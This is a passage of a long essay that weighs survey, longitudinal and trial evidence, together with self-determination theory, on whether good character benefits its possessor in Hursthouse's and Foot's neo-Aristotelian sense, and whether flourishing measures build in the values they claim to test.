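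Dropout is a bigger worry. Only 62 per cent of the first-wave participants answered the second survey, ranging from 23.5 per cent in Hong Kong to 90.5 per cent in China. If unforgiving people whose lives had gone badly were the least likely to answer, the analysis would miss some of the harm. Cowden and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, and got nearly the same results when they instead weighted the answers of those who replied. Both methods rely on first-wave data to account for who dropped out, and *Cohort update* acknowledges that people may have dropped out for reasons those data don't capture.

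The surveys were also only about fourteen months apart on average, which is short for testing a claim about character. The national averages ranged from about ten months in Hong Kong to nearly nineteen in Australia, leaving aside mainland China, where both surveys took place in 2024. Satisfaction and meaning usually change little in a year or two, so there may have been little change for forgiveness to explain.

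The third wave allows a better design. VanderWeele and colleagues plan to examine how a change in a trait between the first two waves predicts outcomes in the third, adjusting for answers in the first. Those answers come before the change, so they can't result from it, and adjusting for them no longer risks removing the benefit the researchers are looking for. If people who became more forgiving between 2023 and 2024 were happier in 2025 than similar people who didn't, that would be better evidence than anything in the table. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since something else in 2024, such as a new marriage, might have made people both more forgiving and happier. The team expects to publish these analyses together in January 2027.

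### Longer follow-ups and self-rated character

Some earlier studies allowed more time for a trait's effects to appear. Cowden and colleagues describe one in which Chen and colleagues followed young American adults, the children of nurses, for three to six years. Forgiving people did better on 11 of 25 outcomes. The associations were clearest for psychological outcomes such as depression, life satisfaction and self-esteem, and weaker for physical health. Young adults are mostly healthy, so a few years may be too short to see a physical effect.

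Dorota Wȩziak-Białowolska, who helped test the flourishing questions across cultures, has studied character more broadly. She told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that she and her colleagues had asked people to rate themselves on five statements, including the one about always acting to promote good. The results linked good character with less depression and possibly with better cardiovascular health. The cardiovascular results are useful because people can't improve them just by having a high opinion of themselves. But people who readily give up a pleasure now for a greater one later may also find it easier to eat well and stop smoking. In that case, self-control would explain their healthier hearts, and a selfish person with equal self-control would have a healthier heart too.

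A preprint, *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study*, reports that each of the six domains measured in the first wave, including character, predicted the others in the second, even after extensive adjustment. Showing love or care was among the more prominent predictors of later flourishing scores, along with hope, social support, marriage and freedom to pursue what matters most. This fits Hursthouse's claim, although all these measures are self-reported.

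According to VanderWeele and colleagues, the economist David Blanchflower objects that many of the GFS questions are "basically measuring the same thing", a single underlying level of well-being. If so, one would expect one domain to predict another, and character would have no special part in it. VanderWeele and colleagues strongly disagree. The forgiveness results give them some support, since the fuller adjustment removed the association with happiness but only halved the associations with promoting good and showing love. If all these questions measured the same thing, one would expect the associations to shrink by similar amounts.

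### Character as other people see it

Self-ratings of virtue can be inaccurate, as the earlier example of the modest and the complacent woman illustrates. *Being good to look good* proposes that how people describe their own moral character partly reflects a wish to appear good, and that those who claim a strong moral character will therefore judge others harshly and play down their own wrongdoing. Someone who wants to look good probably also wants to look happy, and this alone could produce a correlation between self-rated virtue and self-rated well-being, even among people who lack both.

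In *Are moral people happier?*, Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025) avoided this problem by asking other people about a person's character. Jessie Sun explains in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?* that philosophers and cultures disagree about what a good person is like, so the researchers chose what to ask about by having Americans rate how relevant a wide range of personality traits are to morality. People rated compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability as most relevant. Callicles would not have chosen this list, but it is closer to what Foot and Hursthouse mean by virtue than a question about promoting good is.

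The researchers carried out three studies. In the first, people close to American undergraduates described the students' character, in samples of 221 and 286 students. In the second, 711 Chinese employees described their co-workers' character and rated their own well-being. In the third, which was designed to reach the extremes, Americans named the most moral, the least moral and some morally average people they knew. The researchers then asked 281 of the people named about their well-being, and got a second opinion on their character from someone else who knew them.

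People with better reputations generally reported greater well-being and more meaning in life. The association mostly held up when the researchers controlled for religiosity and other background factors. It also held up when they controlled for how much the informants liked the person, which matters because people may attribute virtues to someone whose company they enjoy. Kindness and integrity were related to well-being about equally strongly. The result for integrity is more interesting, because kind people might simply end up with more friends, while being honest often means giving something up.

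These studies don't follow people over time, so they can't show whether good character came before well-being. Misery can make a person irritable and unreliable, and the people around them may attribute this to bad character. The third study also relies on questionnaires from people whom an acquaintance considers among the least moral they know, and those who agree to take part may not be typical of such people.

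In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to compare a just man whom everyone thinks unjust with an unjust man whom everyone thinks just. Only such a comparison would show what justice itself is worth, because a reputation for justice brings friends, trust and good marriages whether or not the person deserves it. Sun and colleagues measured character through reputation, so a successful hypocrite would count as moral in their data, and their results can't separate the benefits of being moral from the benefits of being thought moral.

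*What is the moral person like?*, by Pringle, Sun and Carlson, offers a partial way to separate the benefits of being good from those of being thought good. It divides impressions of a person's character into what the person and their acquaintances agree on, what only the person sees, and what only the acquaintances see. If well-being were associated mainly with what only the acquaintances see, that would suggest that people gain from being thought good. If it were associated mainly with the shared part, Hursthouse would have better evidence, since *Agreement on the perception of moral character* treats agreement between observers as evidence of a real trait. The shared impression could still be wrong, though, because a skilled hypocrite might fool himself as well as his acquaintances.

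Hursthouse doesn't have to accept Glaucon's challenge in full. She claims that virtue is the best bet in human life as it usually goes, and good people do tend to get a reputation for being good. Honesty still benefits honest people if it does so partly because others come to trust them. Her claim requires that being honest is a more reliable way to gain that trust than pretending to be honest, and nobody has yet compared the two by following people for long enough.

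### Trials that try to instil a trait

Randomized trials address hidden factors directly, because random assignment should make cheerful people and people from gentle families equally common in both groups.

The psychologist Everett Worthington, a co-author of the GFS forgiveness analysis, developed a forgiveness programme called REACH. *Efficacy of the REACH Forgiveness Intervention in Indian College Students* describes its five steps. People remember the hurt, try to empathize with the person who caused it, offer forgiveness as an altruistic gift, commit to it, and hold on to it when doubts return. These steps are meant to bring about emotional forgiveness, which the programme distinguishes from a decision to forgive. Further exercises are meant to make people more forgiving in general.

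Man Yee Ho, Worthington and colleagues (2024) tested a workbook version in *International REACH forgiveness intervention*, with about 4,600 people in Colombia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Africa and Ukraine. Half received the workbook at once, and the others waited two weeks for it. After those two weeks, the workbook group was less unforgiving than the waiting group by about half a standard deviation, and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety by about a fifth of a standard deviation. With a difference of a fifth, a randomly chosen person from the workbook group would be less depressed than one from the waiting group about 56 per cent of the time. That is quite a good result for a workbook that people can complete on their own in a few hours.

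The forgiveness trial's effect is also considerably larger than the GFS associations, where the difference in depression was close to zero. The two results are compatible, because people who join a forgiveness trial usually have a particular hurt they want to get over, so they have more to gain than the average adult. The trial's effect was also measured after two weeks rather than a year, and relief may fade.

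The waiting group is a weak comparison. All the participants reported their own symptoms, and those in the waiting group knew they hadn't yet received any help, while the others had just spent hours on an exercise they hoped would make them feel better. Once the waiting group got the workbook, no untreated group remained, so the trial can't show how long the benefit over no treatment would have lasted.

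Researchers have run far more trials of kindness and gratitude. In the kindness experiments, participants might do several good deeds in a week or spend a small sum on somebody else. *Happy to help?* (Curry, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) combined 27 such experiments, with about 4,000 participants, and estimated that being kind raised participants' own well-being by 0.28 standard deviations.

In gratitude trials, participants typically list things they are thankful for or write a letter to someone who helped them. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from nearly 25,000 people in 28 countries and found an average gain in well-being of 0.19 standard deviations.

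The apparent size of the gain depends on what the comparison group does. An earlier meta-analysis, *Thankful for the little things* (Davis, Choe and colleagues, 2016), found that gratitude exercises raised well-being more than neutral tasks did, but no more than other exercises designed to make people feel better. If writing a letter of thanks lifts people's spirits about as much as any other pleasant and hopeful activity, the trials show that such activities are good for people, and the benefit may have nothing to do with gratitude being a virtue.

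### From a few weeks to a whole life

These trials can directly show, at most, that certain exercises make people feel somewhat better for a while. Hursthouse's claim is about people who are kind or grateful by character. A student in a trial might do five good deeds on a Tuesday because a psychologist asked her to, whereas a kind person would do them because somebody needed help. The student may enjoy the novelty, or the feeling of being a good person, and both could wear off long before kindness became a habit. The benefit might instead grow with practice, as it does with physical exercise, but trials of a few weeks are too short to find out.

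These trials also leave out cases where virtue requires a serious sacrifice. Participants choose kind acts that they can easily manage, and researchers don't ask them to report a corrupt employer or give up a career to look after a parent. A critic of Hursthouse could accept all these results and still say that small kindnesses are pleasant but real virtue is a burden. To answer the critic, researchers would need to follow people who had sacrificed a lot to do the right thing and compare them with people who had faced the same choice and put themselves first.

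No one can randomly assign people to a lifetime of vice, but doctors became certain that smoking kills without randomly assigning anyone to a lifetime of smoking. They followed smokers and non-smokers for decades, found that heavier smokers died sooner and that people who quit did better, and worked out how smoke damages the lungs. Heavy smokers were also well over ten times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer, and it was hard to think of a hidden factor that could explain such a large difference.

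Hursthouse compares virtue to medical advice, so it is fair to ask for the kind of evidence that supports medical advice. The evidence on character so far has few of the same features. *Differential Effects of Decisional and Emotional Forgiveness*, a scoping review, covers longitudinal studies that surveyed people at intervals of a few days to a year. The associations are so small that a modest hidden factor could account for them. Still, different kinds of results mostly point in the same direction. People whom others consider good report better lives, forgiving people do slightly better or no worse a year later, and practising forgiveness, kindness or gratitude helps a little in the short run. These results count against the view that virtue usually makes its possessor miserable, but they don't come close to showing that virtue is the best bet.

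### If virtue turned out not to pay

Suppose a much better study followed people from youth to old age, with good measures of character from several observers, and found that just and honest people did no better than others. That finding would have different consequences for Hursthouse and for Foot.

If a study found that good character didn't improve people's satisfaction or health, it would seriously threaten Hursthouse's claim that virtue benefits its possessor. She could reply that flourishing also includes living well in a sense that only a virtuous person fully appreciates. John McDowell has gone further, suggesting that a virtuous person doesn't count what virtue rules out as a loss. If that is right, no study could show that virtue makes people worse off, because whatever they gave up for it was no loss. But then good results couldn't support her claim either. Hursthouse's comparison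 with medical advice also loses its point if benefit includes nothing that a less virtuous person would recognize, such as health, friends or enjoyment. Parents who raise their children to be honest for the children's own sake surely hope for some of these too.

A contrary result in one society would be easier for her to explain. Exercise may do more harm than good in a city with filthy air, but doctors elsewhere needn't change their advice. Similarly, honest people might do badly under a corrupt government because officials punish them. To avoid explaining away every failure like this, she would have to say in advance which conditions make honesty harmful, and expect honest people to do better where those conditions are absent. If they did worse in well-governed countries too, the advice to be honest would be wrong.

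Such a result would do less damage to Hursthouse's account of what makes a trait a virtue. She judges traits by all four ends, only one of which involves individual enjoyment. A trait that did nothing for its possessor could still help people raise children and live together. But she also wants the traits that make someone a good human being to be largely the same as those that benefit that person, and she would have to weaken or give up that connection.

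Foot's view depends less on whether good character benefits its possessor. In *Natural Goodness* she takes up a remark by the philosopher Peter Geach that "men need virtues as bees need stings". A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but bees need stings to defend the hive, and a worker bee without one would be defective however long it lived. Geach's point is that human beings likewise need justice and courage, even though a just or brave person may die because of them.

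By this standard, comparing just individuals with unjust ones is the wrong test. If researchers compared bees that had stung an intruder with bees that hadn't, they would find that stinging is disastrous for the bee. To learn whether bees need stings, they would have to compare hives. The matching study for human beings would examine what happens to families, villages or firms in which people can't rely on one another's promises. Someone who breaks promises in a community of trustworthy people may do very well, but only because the others keep theirs. A null result for individuals is therefore compatible with a large benefit to the group, and surveys that record each person's answers separately could easily miss that benefit.

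Evidence would count against Foot's view only if it showed that human beings get along perfectly well without justice. If the members of some communities kept promises only when it suited them, yet raised their children, settled their disputes and looked after their sick as well as people elsewhere, it would be hard to maintain that justice plays a part in how human beings live. Nothing in the research on forgiveness, kindness or gratitude suggests this, but it wasn't designed to find it.

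Foot still treats the individual's own good as relevant, since on Lott's reading the virtues fit a person for the life that is good for human beings. If just people did consistently worse than unjust people, even when they had good luck and nobody persecuted them, a defender of Foot would have to explain why traits that fit people for a human life leave them living it so badly. The comparison with bees doesn't explain this, because worker bees have no lives of their own to plan, and a human being can ask why the group should come first.

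Foot's hardest cases are Germans who refused to go along with the Nazis and wrote farewell letters to their families before their execution. She thinks that in one sense they gave up their happiness, but that they could not have found it by cooperating, since they would have had to live with what they had done. In a follow-up study, these men would appear only among the people who didn't answer the second survey.

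## Research on basic psychological needs

Geach's remark about bees and stings is about what human beings need, whereas most of the findings so far are correlations. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, makes claims much closer in form to Geach's. According to the theory, every human being needs autonomy, competence and relatedness to be psychologically well, much as everyone needs vitamins to be physically well.

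Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, define each need by the experiences that satisfy or frustrate it:

| Need | Satisfied when people | Frustrated when people |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | act willingly and stand behind what they do | feel pressured, or pushed in a direction they don't want |
| Competence | feel effective and extend their skills | feel like failures, or helpless |
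| Relatedness | feel close to others and matter to them | feel lonely or excluded |

Frustrating a need is worse than leaving it unsatisfied. A man who spends a quiet week alone does little to satisfy his need for relatedness, but colleagues who fall silent whenever he walks in actively frustrate it.

### The test for a need

In self-determination theory, something is a basic need rather than just a want only if satisfying it contributes to wellness and frustrating it raises the risk of ill-being, such as depression. Both must hold for everyone, regardless of culture, personality, or whether they value the need. Vansteenkiste and colleagues add that a basic need must be psychological rather than physical, an evolved part of human nature, and distinct from the other needs.

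VanderWeele chose his domains partly because nearly everyone wants them, but by this test it doesn't matter what people want. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C although none of them had heard of it. Vansteenkiste and colleagues point out that buying things, even things people badly want, doesn't necessarily make them better off. They think people crave security mainly when their basic needs are frustrated, and that meaning results from having those needs satisfied. So at least two of the six domains in the flourishing score, financial security and meaning, would probably fail the test.

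They treat a desire for power similarly, as a possible sign that someone feels trapped. This gives the theory a reply to Callicles that a survey of desires couldn't provide. Even if he is right that strong people want to rule others, he may be wrong about what they need.

Researchers can check whether valuing something matters by including it in the analysis:

wellness = a + b × satisfaction + c × desire + d × (satisfaction × desire) + error

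Here d measures how much more people benefit from satisfaction if they want the thing. The theory predicts that b is clearly positive and that d is small in comparison.

Some proposed needs have failed the test or remain in doubt. Frank Martela and Ryan examined beneficence, the feeling of having a good effect on others. This feeling added to people's well-being, but the feeling of having a bad effect on others didn't predict ill-being once they controlled for the three established needs. They concluded that beneficence improves people's lives but isn't a basic need. Whether novelty is a basic need is undecided. In one set of studies, people benefited from new experiences whether or not they liked novelty, but another found some evidence that the benefit depended on how open to experience they were.

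In self-determination theory, a basic need must hold for everyone, so claims about these needs are stronger than Thompson's natural-historical judgments, which allow for exceptions. Even a few people who thrived for years without any relatedness would be a serious problem for the theory.

### What the studies have found

The most widely used questionnaire on basic psychological needs has 24 statements, such as "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake". Researchers tested it on 1,051 people, aged 20 on average, in China, Belgium, the United States and Peru. According to *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration Scale*, need satisfaction was associated with vitality and satisfaction with life, need frustration was associated with depressive symptoms, and the results were equivalent in all four countries.

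*Polish Adaptation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* gives typical correlations from a single country:

| Need | Satisfaction of the need with life satisfaction | Frustration of the need with depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Relatedness | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Competence | 0.55 | 0.58 |

These are large correlations by the standards of psychology, but they don't show that people need these things to be well. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, a third of the people below the median on one will be above the median on the other. Many Poles with below-average autonomy are therefore probably quite satisfied with life. Random errors in the answers may hide a stricter connection, and having below-average autonomy isn't the same as being deprived of it. To show that autonomy is essential, researchers would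 have to study people who have long been deprived of it and find that hardly any are doing well.

Some of the agreement also comes from the questions themselves. Depression itself is likely to make someone agree with "I feel insecure about my abilities", a statement used to measure frustrated competence. The needs can also be hard to tell apart. In *Satisfied and Secured*, scores for the three needs correlated so strongly, at 0.73 to 0.81, that the researchers merged them into one. Such data can support the claim that people need something of this general kind, but not that they have exactly three needs. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (Martela and Ryan, 2023) accepts that the number of needs is open to debate.

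Larger studies and meta-analyses have mostly produced results similar to those of smaller studies. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe a study by Louis Tay and Ed Diener in 123 countries, in which each of the three needs was independently related to well-being. Most of these associations remained after controlling for income and for whether people had enough food, shelter, safety and respect. *How well does satisfaction of basic psychological needs predict subjective well-being?* (2023) summarizes a study of 27 European countries in which need satisfaction was strongly related to happiness, life satisfaction and meaning, while household income and social position were much more weakly related to them.

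Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024) combined 881 samples, totalling 443,556 people, and found that support for people's needs from parents, teachers, managers and others was strongly associated with well-being. The association was generally stable across cultures. *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024), a meta-analysis covering 126,423 people, found a correlation of 0.30 between parents' support for autonomy and their children's well-being (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.33). This refines the earlier example of affectionate care, since a parent can be very affectionate and still make every decision for a child.

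Even supporters of the theory don't regard it as settled that the needs are universal. Howard and Slemp (2026) have built a public database of about 30,000 results from over 2,000 articles, partly because single studies and small databases are poorly suited to testing this. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing*, which builds a general theory of well-being partly on this research, acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of its sources come from North America and Europe.

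### A way of living and its by-products

In *Eudaimonia as a way of living*, Ryan and Martela connect the theory to Aristotle. They see eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for living well, as a way of living that usually produces happiness, vitality and a sense of meaning. They think many psychologists are mistaken to treat it as a deeper kind of happiness. They point out that Solon, in Herodotus, says nobody can judge a man's eudaimonia until he is dead, which would be a strange thing to say about a feeling.

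If researchers can describe eudaimonia as a way of living, without mentioning how it feels, they can test whether people who live that way are happier. Defining it as a feeling of fulfilment would instead make it true by definition that people who live eudaimonically feel fulfilled. Ryan and Martela propose testing four ways of living: pursuing goals such as friendship and personal growth rather than money and fame, acting autonomously, paying attention to what is happening in and around oneself, and being benevolent.

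Ryan and Martela cite a two-year study by Christopher Niemiec and colleagues, in which people who valued and achieved intrinsic goals gained in well-being. Those who achieved wealth, fame or a good image did not, and they had more symptoms of ill-being. In a survey of American lawyers, those who mainly sought money were less happy than those who used their profession to do good, even after the researchers allowed for income.

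The best evidence about benevolence comes from an experiment in which participants played a computer game. Good scores led to anonymous donations to people in need, but only half the participants knew this. Those who knew enjoyed the game more, found it more meaningful and had more energy afterwards. They never met the people they helped, so gratitude or company can't explain the difference. But a few minutes of helpful play is very different from a benevolent life.

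The way of living and its results partly overlap. Autonomy is one of the four ways of living, and it is also one of the needs whose satisfaction is supposed to explain why living that way makes people happy. We should therefore expect people who act autonomously to report more autonomy. The test is more informative for benevolence and the choice of goals, which researchers can describe without mentioning any of the needs.

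Ryan and Martela also accept that fighting an oppressive government can make someone less cheerful, or get them killed, without making their life a worse one. So their claim, like Hursthouse's, is about what usually happens.

### Three philosophical uses

In the conference paper *Wisdom and the Origins of Moral Knowledge*, Randall Curren (2017) asks how people could come to know what is good for them. Aristotle thought ethical knowledge starts from experience, and people who have never done anything fine don't know how satisfying it is. Curren keeps this idea but drops Aristotle's view that philosophical contemplation is the most rewarding activity, because he sees no empirical support for it. He adopts the three psychological needs instead.

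Curren regards the good and bad feelings that come with satisfied and frustrated needs as natural signs of what helps or hinders flourishing. He means only that what helps or hinders flourishing causes these feelings, so people can mistake the cause. A saleswoman who comes home drained every evening may be suffering because she deceives her customers or because she has a long commute. Self-determination theory helps people interpret such feelings by describing which conditions usually cause which feelings.

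This makes Thompson's suggestion that human beings know their own form partly from within somewhat more concrete, but such signs are weak evidence on their own. Callicles might feel humiliated whenever he had to keep a promise to someone weaker. Curren could say that this humiliation doesn't come from a real need, but the feeling alone wouldn't show that. Curren would have to rely on research into how people fare when they do and don't keep their promises.

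In the conference paper *Virtue Ethics as Social Science* (2015), Lorraine Besser-Jones wants to use science to find standards for evaluating human lives. She doubts that Foot and Hursthouse can do this by appealing to natural ends. Her reason, much like Fitzpatrick's, is that biology seems to make gene replication the final end. She proposes psychological health as the standard. Doctors can say that smoking is bad for a man who enjoys it, because research shows what smoking does to people. Similarly, she argues, psychologists can say that isolation is bad for people whether or not they mind it, because research shows that exclusion undermines self-control and motivation, while people who belong think better and live longer.

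Besser-Jones admits that psychologists need some idea of what functioning well is before they can identify needs, and replies that medicine has the same limitation. She also departs from Foot by using "health" to mean how an individual is doing as an individual. By that standard, a bee that lacks a sting has nothing wrong with it as long as it is thriving. Needs research therefore supports Besser-Jones's kind of naturalism more directly than Foot's.

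Nancy Snow's *Practical Eudaimonia* (2020) makes more modest use of the research, placing a set of psychological factors between Aristotle's abstract idea of flourishing and the particular virtues. The set could be, for example, autonomy, competence and relatedness, or the psychologist Carol Ryff's six factors, which include purpose in life and personal growth. Research can help show whether a proposed set is realistic for human beings, and which virtues help people attain each good at different stages of life. Snow also requires the set to be Aristotelian in spirit and to fit both liberal values and the richer values of particular communities.

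Much of Snow's paper corrects Ryff. For example, Snow objects that relying on other people's judgment needn't show a lack of autonomy, since a person may have good reasons to consult a spouse about an important decision. She also rules out immoral purposes, such as becoming the best Mafia don in New Jersey. These corrections are sensible, but they weaken the link with the evidence. Ryff's results come from a measure that would give a purposeful Mafia don a high score for purpose, and nobody has shown that Snow's corrected version would produce the same results.

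### Whether wellness is just another thing people value

A critic can object that people need autonomy only if they want what psychologists call wellness, just as a burglar needs a crowbar only if he wants to break in. The theory would then depend on what people value after all. Besser-Jones discusses a version of this objection by Valerie Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias, who question whether satisfying needs has any value apart from the positive attitudes it produces.

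She replies with the comparison to physical health. This comparison works well for ill-being, because even Callicles would agree that being depressed and unable to concentrate is bad for him, but less well for some positive outcomes. Self-determination theorists count integrity and personal growth as signs of wellness, and a contented monk or farmer may see no reason to want more growth. The evidence that frustrated needs harm people therefore depends less on disputed values than the evidence that satisfied needs make them thrive.

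### Whether autonomy is a Western value

Some researchers suspect that autonomy matters mainly in countries that prize independence. In response, self-determination theorists distinguish autonomy from independence. On their definition, a young man who lets his parents choose his wife because he trusts them and approves of the custom is acting autonomously, while one who chooses his own wife to impress his friends may not be. In a review of research on education, Ryan, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe their position as "universality without uniformity", meaning that everyone has the same needs but cultures differ in how they support them.

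The evidence is against the simplest version of the objection, that autonomy is only a Western taste. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) found that satisfaction of the need for autonomy was more closely related to young people's well-being in collectivist countries than in individualist ones. Slemp and colleagues found that support for autonomy was less closely related to autonomous motivation in more individualist countries. If autonomy were only a Western taste, both relationships should be stronger in individualist countries.

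But Vite and colleagues also found that the relation between autonomy and ill-being was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia and Europe. A lack of autonomy may do less harm in some places, or people there may express distress differently. The test for a need covers both well-being and ill-being, and the results for ill-being are less favourable to universality than those for well-being.

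The questionnaire also fits the definition imperfectly. Its statement about choice and freedom sounds more like independence than wholehearted agreement. A woman who took over her parents' farm because there was nobody else, and has never wished for another life, might give that statement a low rating. Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, examined whether the questionnaire works the same way in 32 countries and 22 languages, with 76,597 people. They note that there had been little research on how well it works around the world, although it has been in use since 2015.

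### Contented but unjust people

The most important objection for a neo-Aristotelian is that someone can satisfy all three needs while treating others unjustly. A slave owner might run his plantation skilfully, love his family, have his neighbours' respect and never doubt that he is entitled to live as he does. He would probably report plenty of competence, relatedness and autonomy.

Curren answers that people satisfy their needs only when they experience themselves as using their abilities well, which includes affirming the value of other people. The slave owner has that experience with his family and neighbours, and the theory doesn't require him to have it with everyone. Curren could insist on real affirmation of everyone's value, but that would add a moral condition that the questionnaires don't measure.

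Ryan and Martela also argue that cruelty and prejudice more often result from threat and mistreatment than express human nature under good conditions, and that even violence that a culture approves of doesn't usually satisfy people's needs. They cite research in which people who cared most about money, image and status were more prejudiced and more interested in dominating others. *Compassion for others and well-being* (Zhuniq, Winter and Aguilar-Raab, 2025) combined 54 results and found a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and well-being.

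Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) hold that a vulnerability to becoming defensive or antisocial is rooted in our biology, as is the capacity for autonomy. A neo-Aristotelian could compare support for children's needs to a mother bobcat's nursing, as part of normal development, and regard cruelty as a result of its absence. This is a better reply to the objection from nasty traits than simply denying that humans have such traits. But a slave owner may have had a loving childhood. The findings are about what usually happens, and people can be compassionate towards their own group while ignoring everyone else.

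Research on possible further needs makes the difficulty worse. If people needed to treat others well, feeling that they had harmed others should be bad for them in its own right, but beneficence failed this part of the test. Mike Prentice and colleagues have proposed morality as a fourth need, with some initial support from their studies. However, they define it as a person's sense of being moral, which the slave owner also has.

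The theory is more useful for explaining how injustice harms its victims. Enslaved people need autonomy as much as their enslaver does, even if he has raised them not to want it.

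## Whether the measures assume the values they are meant to support

Researchers could add a moral condition to their questionnaire to deal with the contented slave owner, so that nobody who treats others unjustly can get a high score. He would then score low, as a neo-Aristotelian thinks he should. But his low score wouldn't be evidence that injustice is bad for people, because the researchers would have assumed that when they designed the scoring.

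Most real cases are less blatant. A measure can assume its conclusion through its definition of flourishing or its choice of domains. It can also do so by counting a trait toward the same flourishing score the trait is supposed to raise, or through validation against other measures that share its values.

### Definitions, domains and validation

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova imagines a strict Aristotelian who thinks that only virtuous people can flourish and builds this into her measure of well-being. When this researcher studies a community of sociopaths, she finds that their well-being is very low. Her definition guarantees this result, even if her fieldwork is flawless.

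VanderWeele's definition comes fairly close to this. A summary of his measure from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health quotes him as writing that flourishing would "at the very least" require doing well in five areas, one of which is character and virtue. Taken strictly, this means that a person of bad character cannot flourish, whatever the data. But the flourishing score is an average, so a person can score high overall despite scoring low on character. A man who gives himself 0 on both character questions and 10 on the other ten averages 8.33, higher than the average of any country in the GFS on the same twelve questions.

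The choice of domains can favour a trait that no question mentions. Suppose an honest official refuses bribes. She keeps her friends, sleeps well and thinks her work worthwhile, but she stays poor and is never promoted. She scores well on a measure of happiness, relationships and meaning, but worse than a corrupt colleague on a measure of wealth, rank and influence. Researchers acting in good faith could therefore report opposite findings about whether honesty benefits the honest person, depending on which measure they used.

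At a conference described by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, VanderWeele criticized other approaches, partly on Aristotle's authority, for leaving out character. If the results then agree with Aristotle, some of the agreement comes from researchers having used his views to decide what to measure.

Value assumptions are harder to notice in validation, because it looks like a purely technical check. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) describe the usual procedure in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* Researchers say what they want to measure, write the questions, and then check that the answers correlate with the things they should. Ed Diener's five-statement Satisfaction with Life Scale is one of the best-known questionnaires in the field. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* reports that it correlated at 0.62 to 0.68 with two single-question measures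 of much the same kind. If those two questions miss something important about a good life, Diener's scale can miss it too and still pass the check.

Diener and his colleagues also checked the scale against interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois. The interviewers rated how active the people had remained and how much they directed their own learning, and these ratings correlated with the scale at 0.43. Alexandrova and Haybron call this correlation adequate by the standards of the discipline. But a contented old man who liked to sit in his garden and had no wish to learn anything would have counted as evidence against the scale.

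Alexandrova and Haybron mainly object that researchers have no firm idea which correlations a good measure should show. They imagine two measures, one on which relationships matter more than money and one on which money matters more. Both could pass as valid, because both results seem plausible. Real measures differ in a similar way. Some researchers prefer questions that ask people to evaluate their lives, because the answers track income and good government more closely than reports of feelings do. But reports of feelings more closely track whether people had friends to count on and whether others treated them with respect. Statistical tests can't show which of these a measure of well-being ought to track.

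The same thing could happen with character. A researcher who expects good people to flourish will take a positive correlation with character as a sign that her questionnaire works, and might have rewritten the questions if the correlation had been negative. If she later reports the correlation as a discovery about human beings, she is using it both to validate the questionnaire and as a finding.

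### What the two character questions do to the total

Two of the twelve equally weighted questions in the flourishing score are about character. If two people give identical answers to the other ten, but one answers 0 to both character questions and the other answers 10 to both, their scores differ by 20/12, or 1.67 points. That is about twice the gap between people who attend religious services more than once a week and people who never attend, and it would exist even if character had no effect on anything else in life. Few people differ this much in their answers about character, but smaller differences change the score proportionally.

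The overlap also creates a correlation. Imagine that people answered every question by rolling dice, so that the answers were unrelated to one another and all had the same variance, v. The sum of the two character answers has a variance of 2v, and the sum of all twelve has a variance of 12v. The only thing the two sums have in common is the character answers themselves, so their covariance is 2v. This gives:

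correlation = 2v / √(2v × 12v) = √(2/12) ≈ 0.41

Completely meaningless answers would therefore produce a correlation of 0.41 between character and flourishing, nearly as high as the 0.43 that counted in favour of Diener's scale.

People's answers to the twelve questions are correlated, so subtracting 0.41 from a published correlation would not correct for the overlap. VanderWeele and colleagues report alphas for the twelve questions from 0.77 in Kenya to 0.96 in Hong Kong. If every pair of questions correlated at 0.3, alpha would be 0.84, as it is in Indonesia and Spain. With equal variances, the two character questions together would then correlate at 0.74 with the full score and at 0.61 with the other ten questions, so the overlap would inflate the correlation by 0.13.

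Researchers can fix this problem by leaving the two character questions out of the total. The dice players' correlation then falls to zero, and two people who give the same answers to the other ten questions get the same score. But because the same person answers every question, a habit of choosing high numbers could still produce the remaining correlation. Some of the other questions also overlap with character in meaning. If a nurse finds her life worthwhile because she helps people, she reports much the same fact when she says that her life is worthwhile and when she says that she promotes good. The total also still reflects VanderWeele's choice of the ten remaining questions.

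Dropping the character questions also changes what researchers are testing. If good character is part of flourishing, the other ten questions measure only the rest of it. A correlation between character and the answers to those questions would show that good people also tend to be happy, healthy and content with their friends. Hursthouse's comparison with medical advice depends on this kind of result, but the result wouldn't show whether living well consists in having those goods.

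### Alexandrova on mixed claims

Even a ten-question score depends on the judgment that happiness, health and the rest are good for people. Alexandrova has a name for findings of this kind. By her definition, a hypothesis is mixed if it meets two conditions:

- It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
- The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment.

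A prudential judgment is a judgment about what is good for a person. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because it combines an empirical claim with a prudential judgment, since calling something well-being implies that it is good to have. "People of good character flourish" is also mixed, and both "good character" and "flourish" imply value judgments.

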